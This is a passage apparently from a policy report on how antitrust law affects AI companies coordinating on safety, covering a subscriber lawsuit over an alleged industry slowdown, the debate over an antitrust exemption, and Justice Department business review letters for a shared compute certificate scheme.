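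The subscribers allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it within hours. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

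Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a joint refusal to supply gas, but the lawsuit still followed quickly. If Amazon announced a certificate requirement and Google and Microsoft promised the same that afternoon, a developer without a certificate could make a similar accusation against them, and its losses would be much easier to measure.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work needn't wait for an exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage earlier in 2026.

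An antitrust exemption for AI companies has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

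*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint safety testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. An antitrust exemption is one possible remedy. Another is to cooperate within existing law, which the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* gives AI companies more room than the debate suggests.

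Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly opposed a formal exemption in November but thought guidance from the competition authorities would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting authorities weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision that rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

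The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and the question, and it summarised their anonymous answers without giving a count. The responses are therefore more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion. The question was also about slowing the release of new AI capabilities, not about certificates. Providers that all require a certificate could argue that they learn something useful about their customers from it without setting a pace for the industry. But they couldn't count on a court to excuse a joint refusal to serve uncertified customers just because it made AI safer.

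Companies have little current guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines issued in 2000 at the end of its term, and the Justice Department and the FTC began asking for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The old guidelines had a safety zone for collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and the three largest cloud providers together have far more than that.

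Providers that want a common condition could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this route. It would suit a compute scheme because the department could read the rules before any developer lost access to chips. A favourable letter wouldn't stop a developer or a group of subscribers from suing, so the scheme would still need its safeguards.
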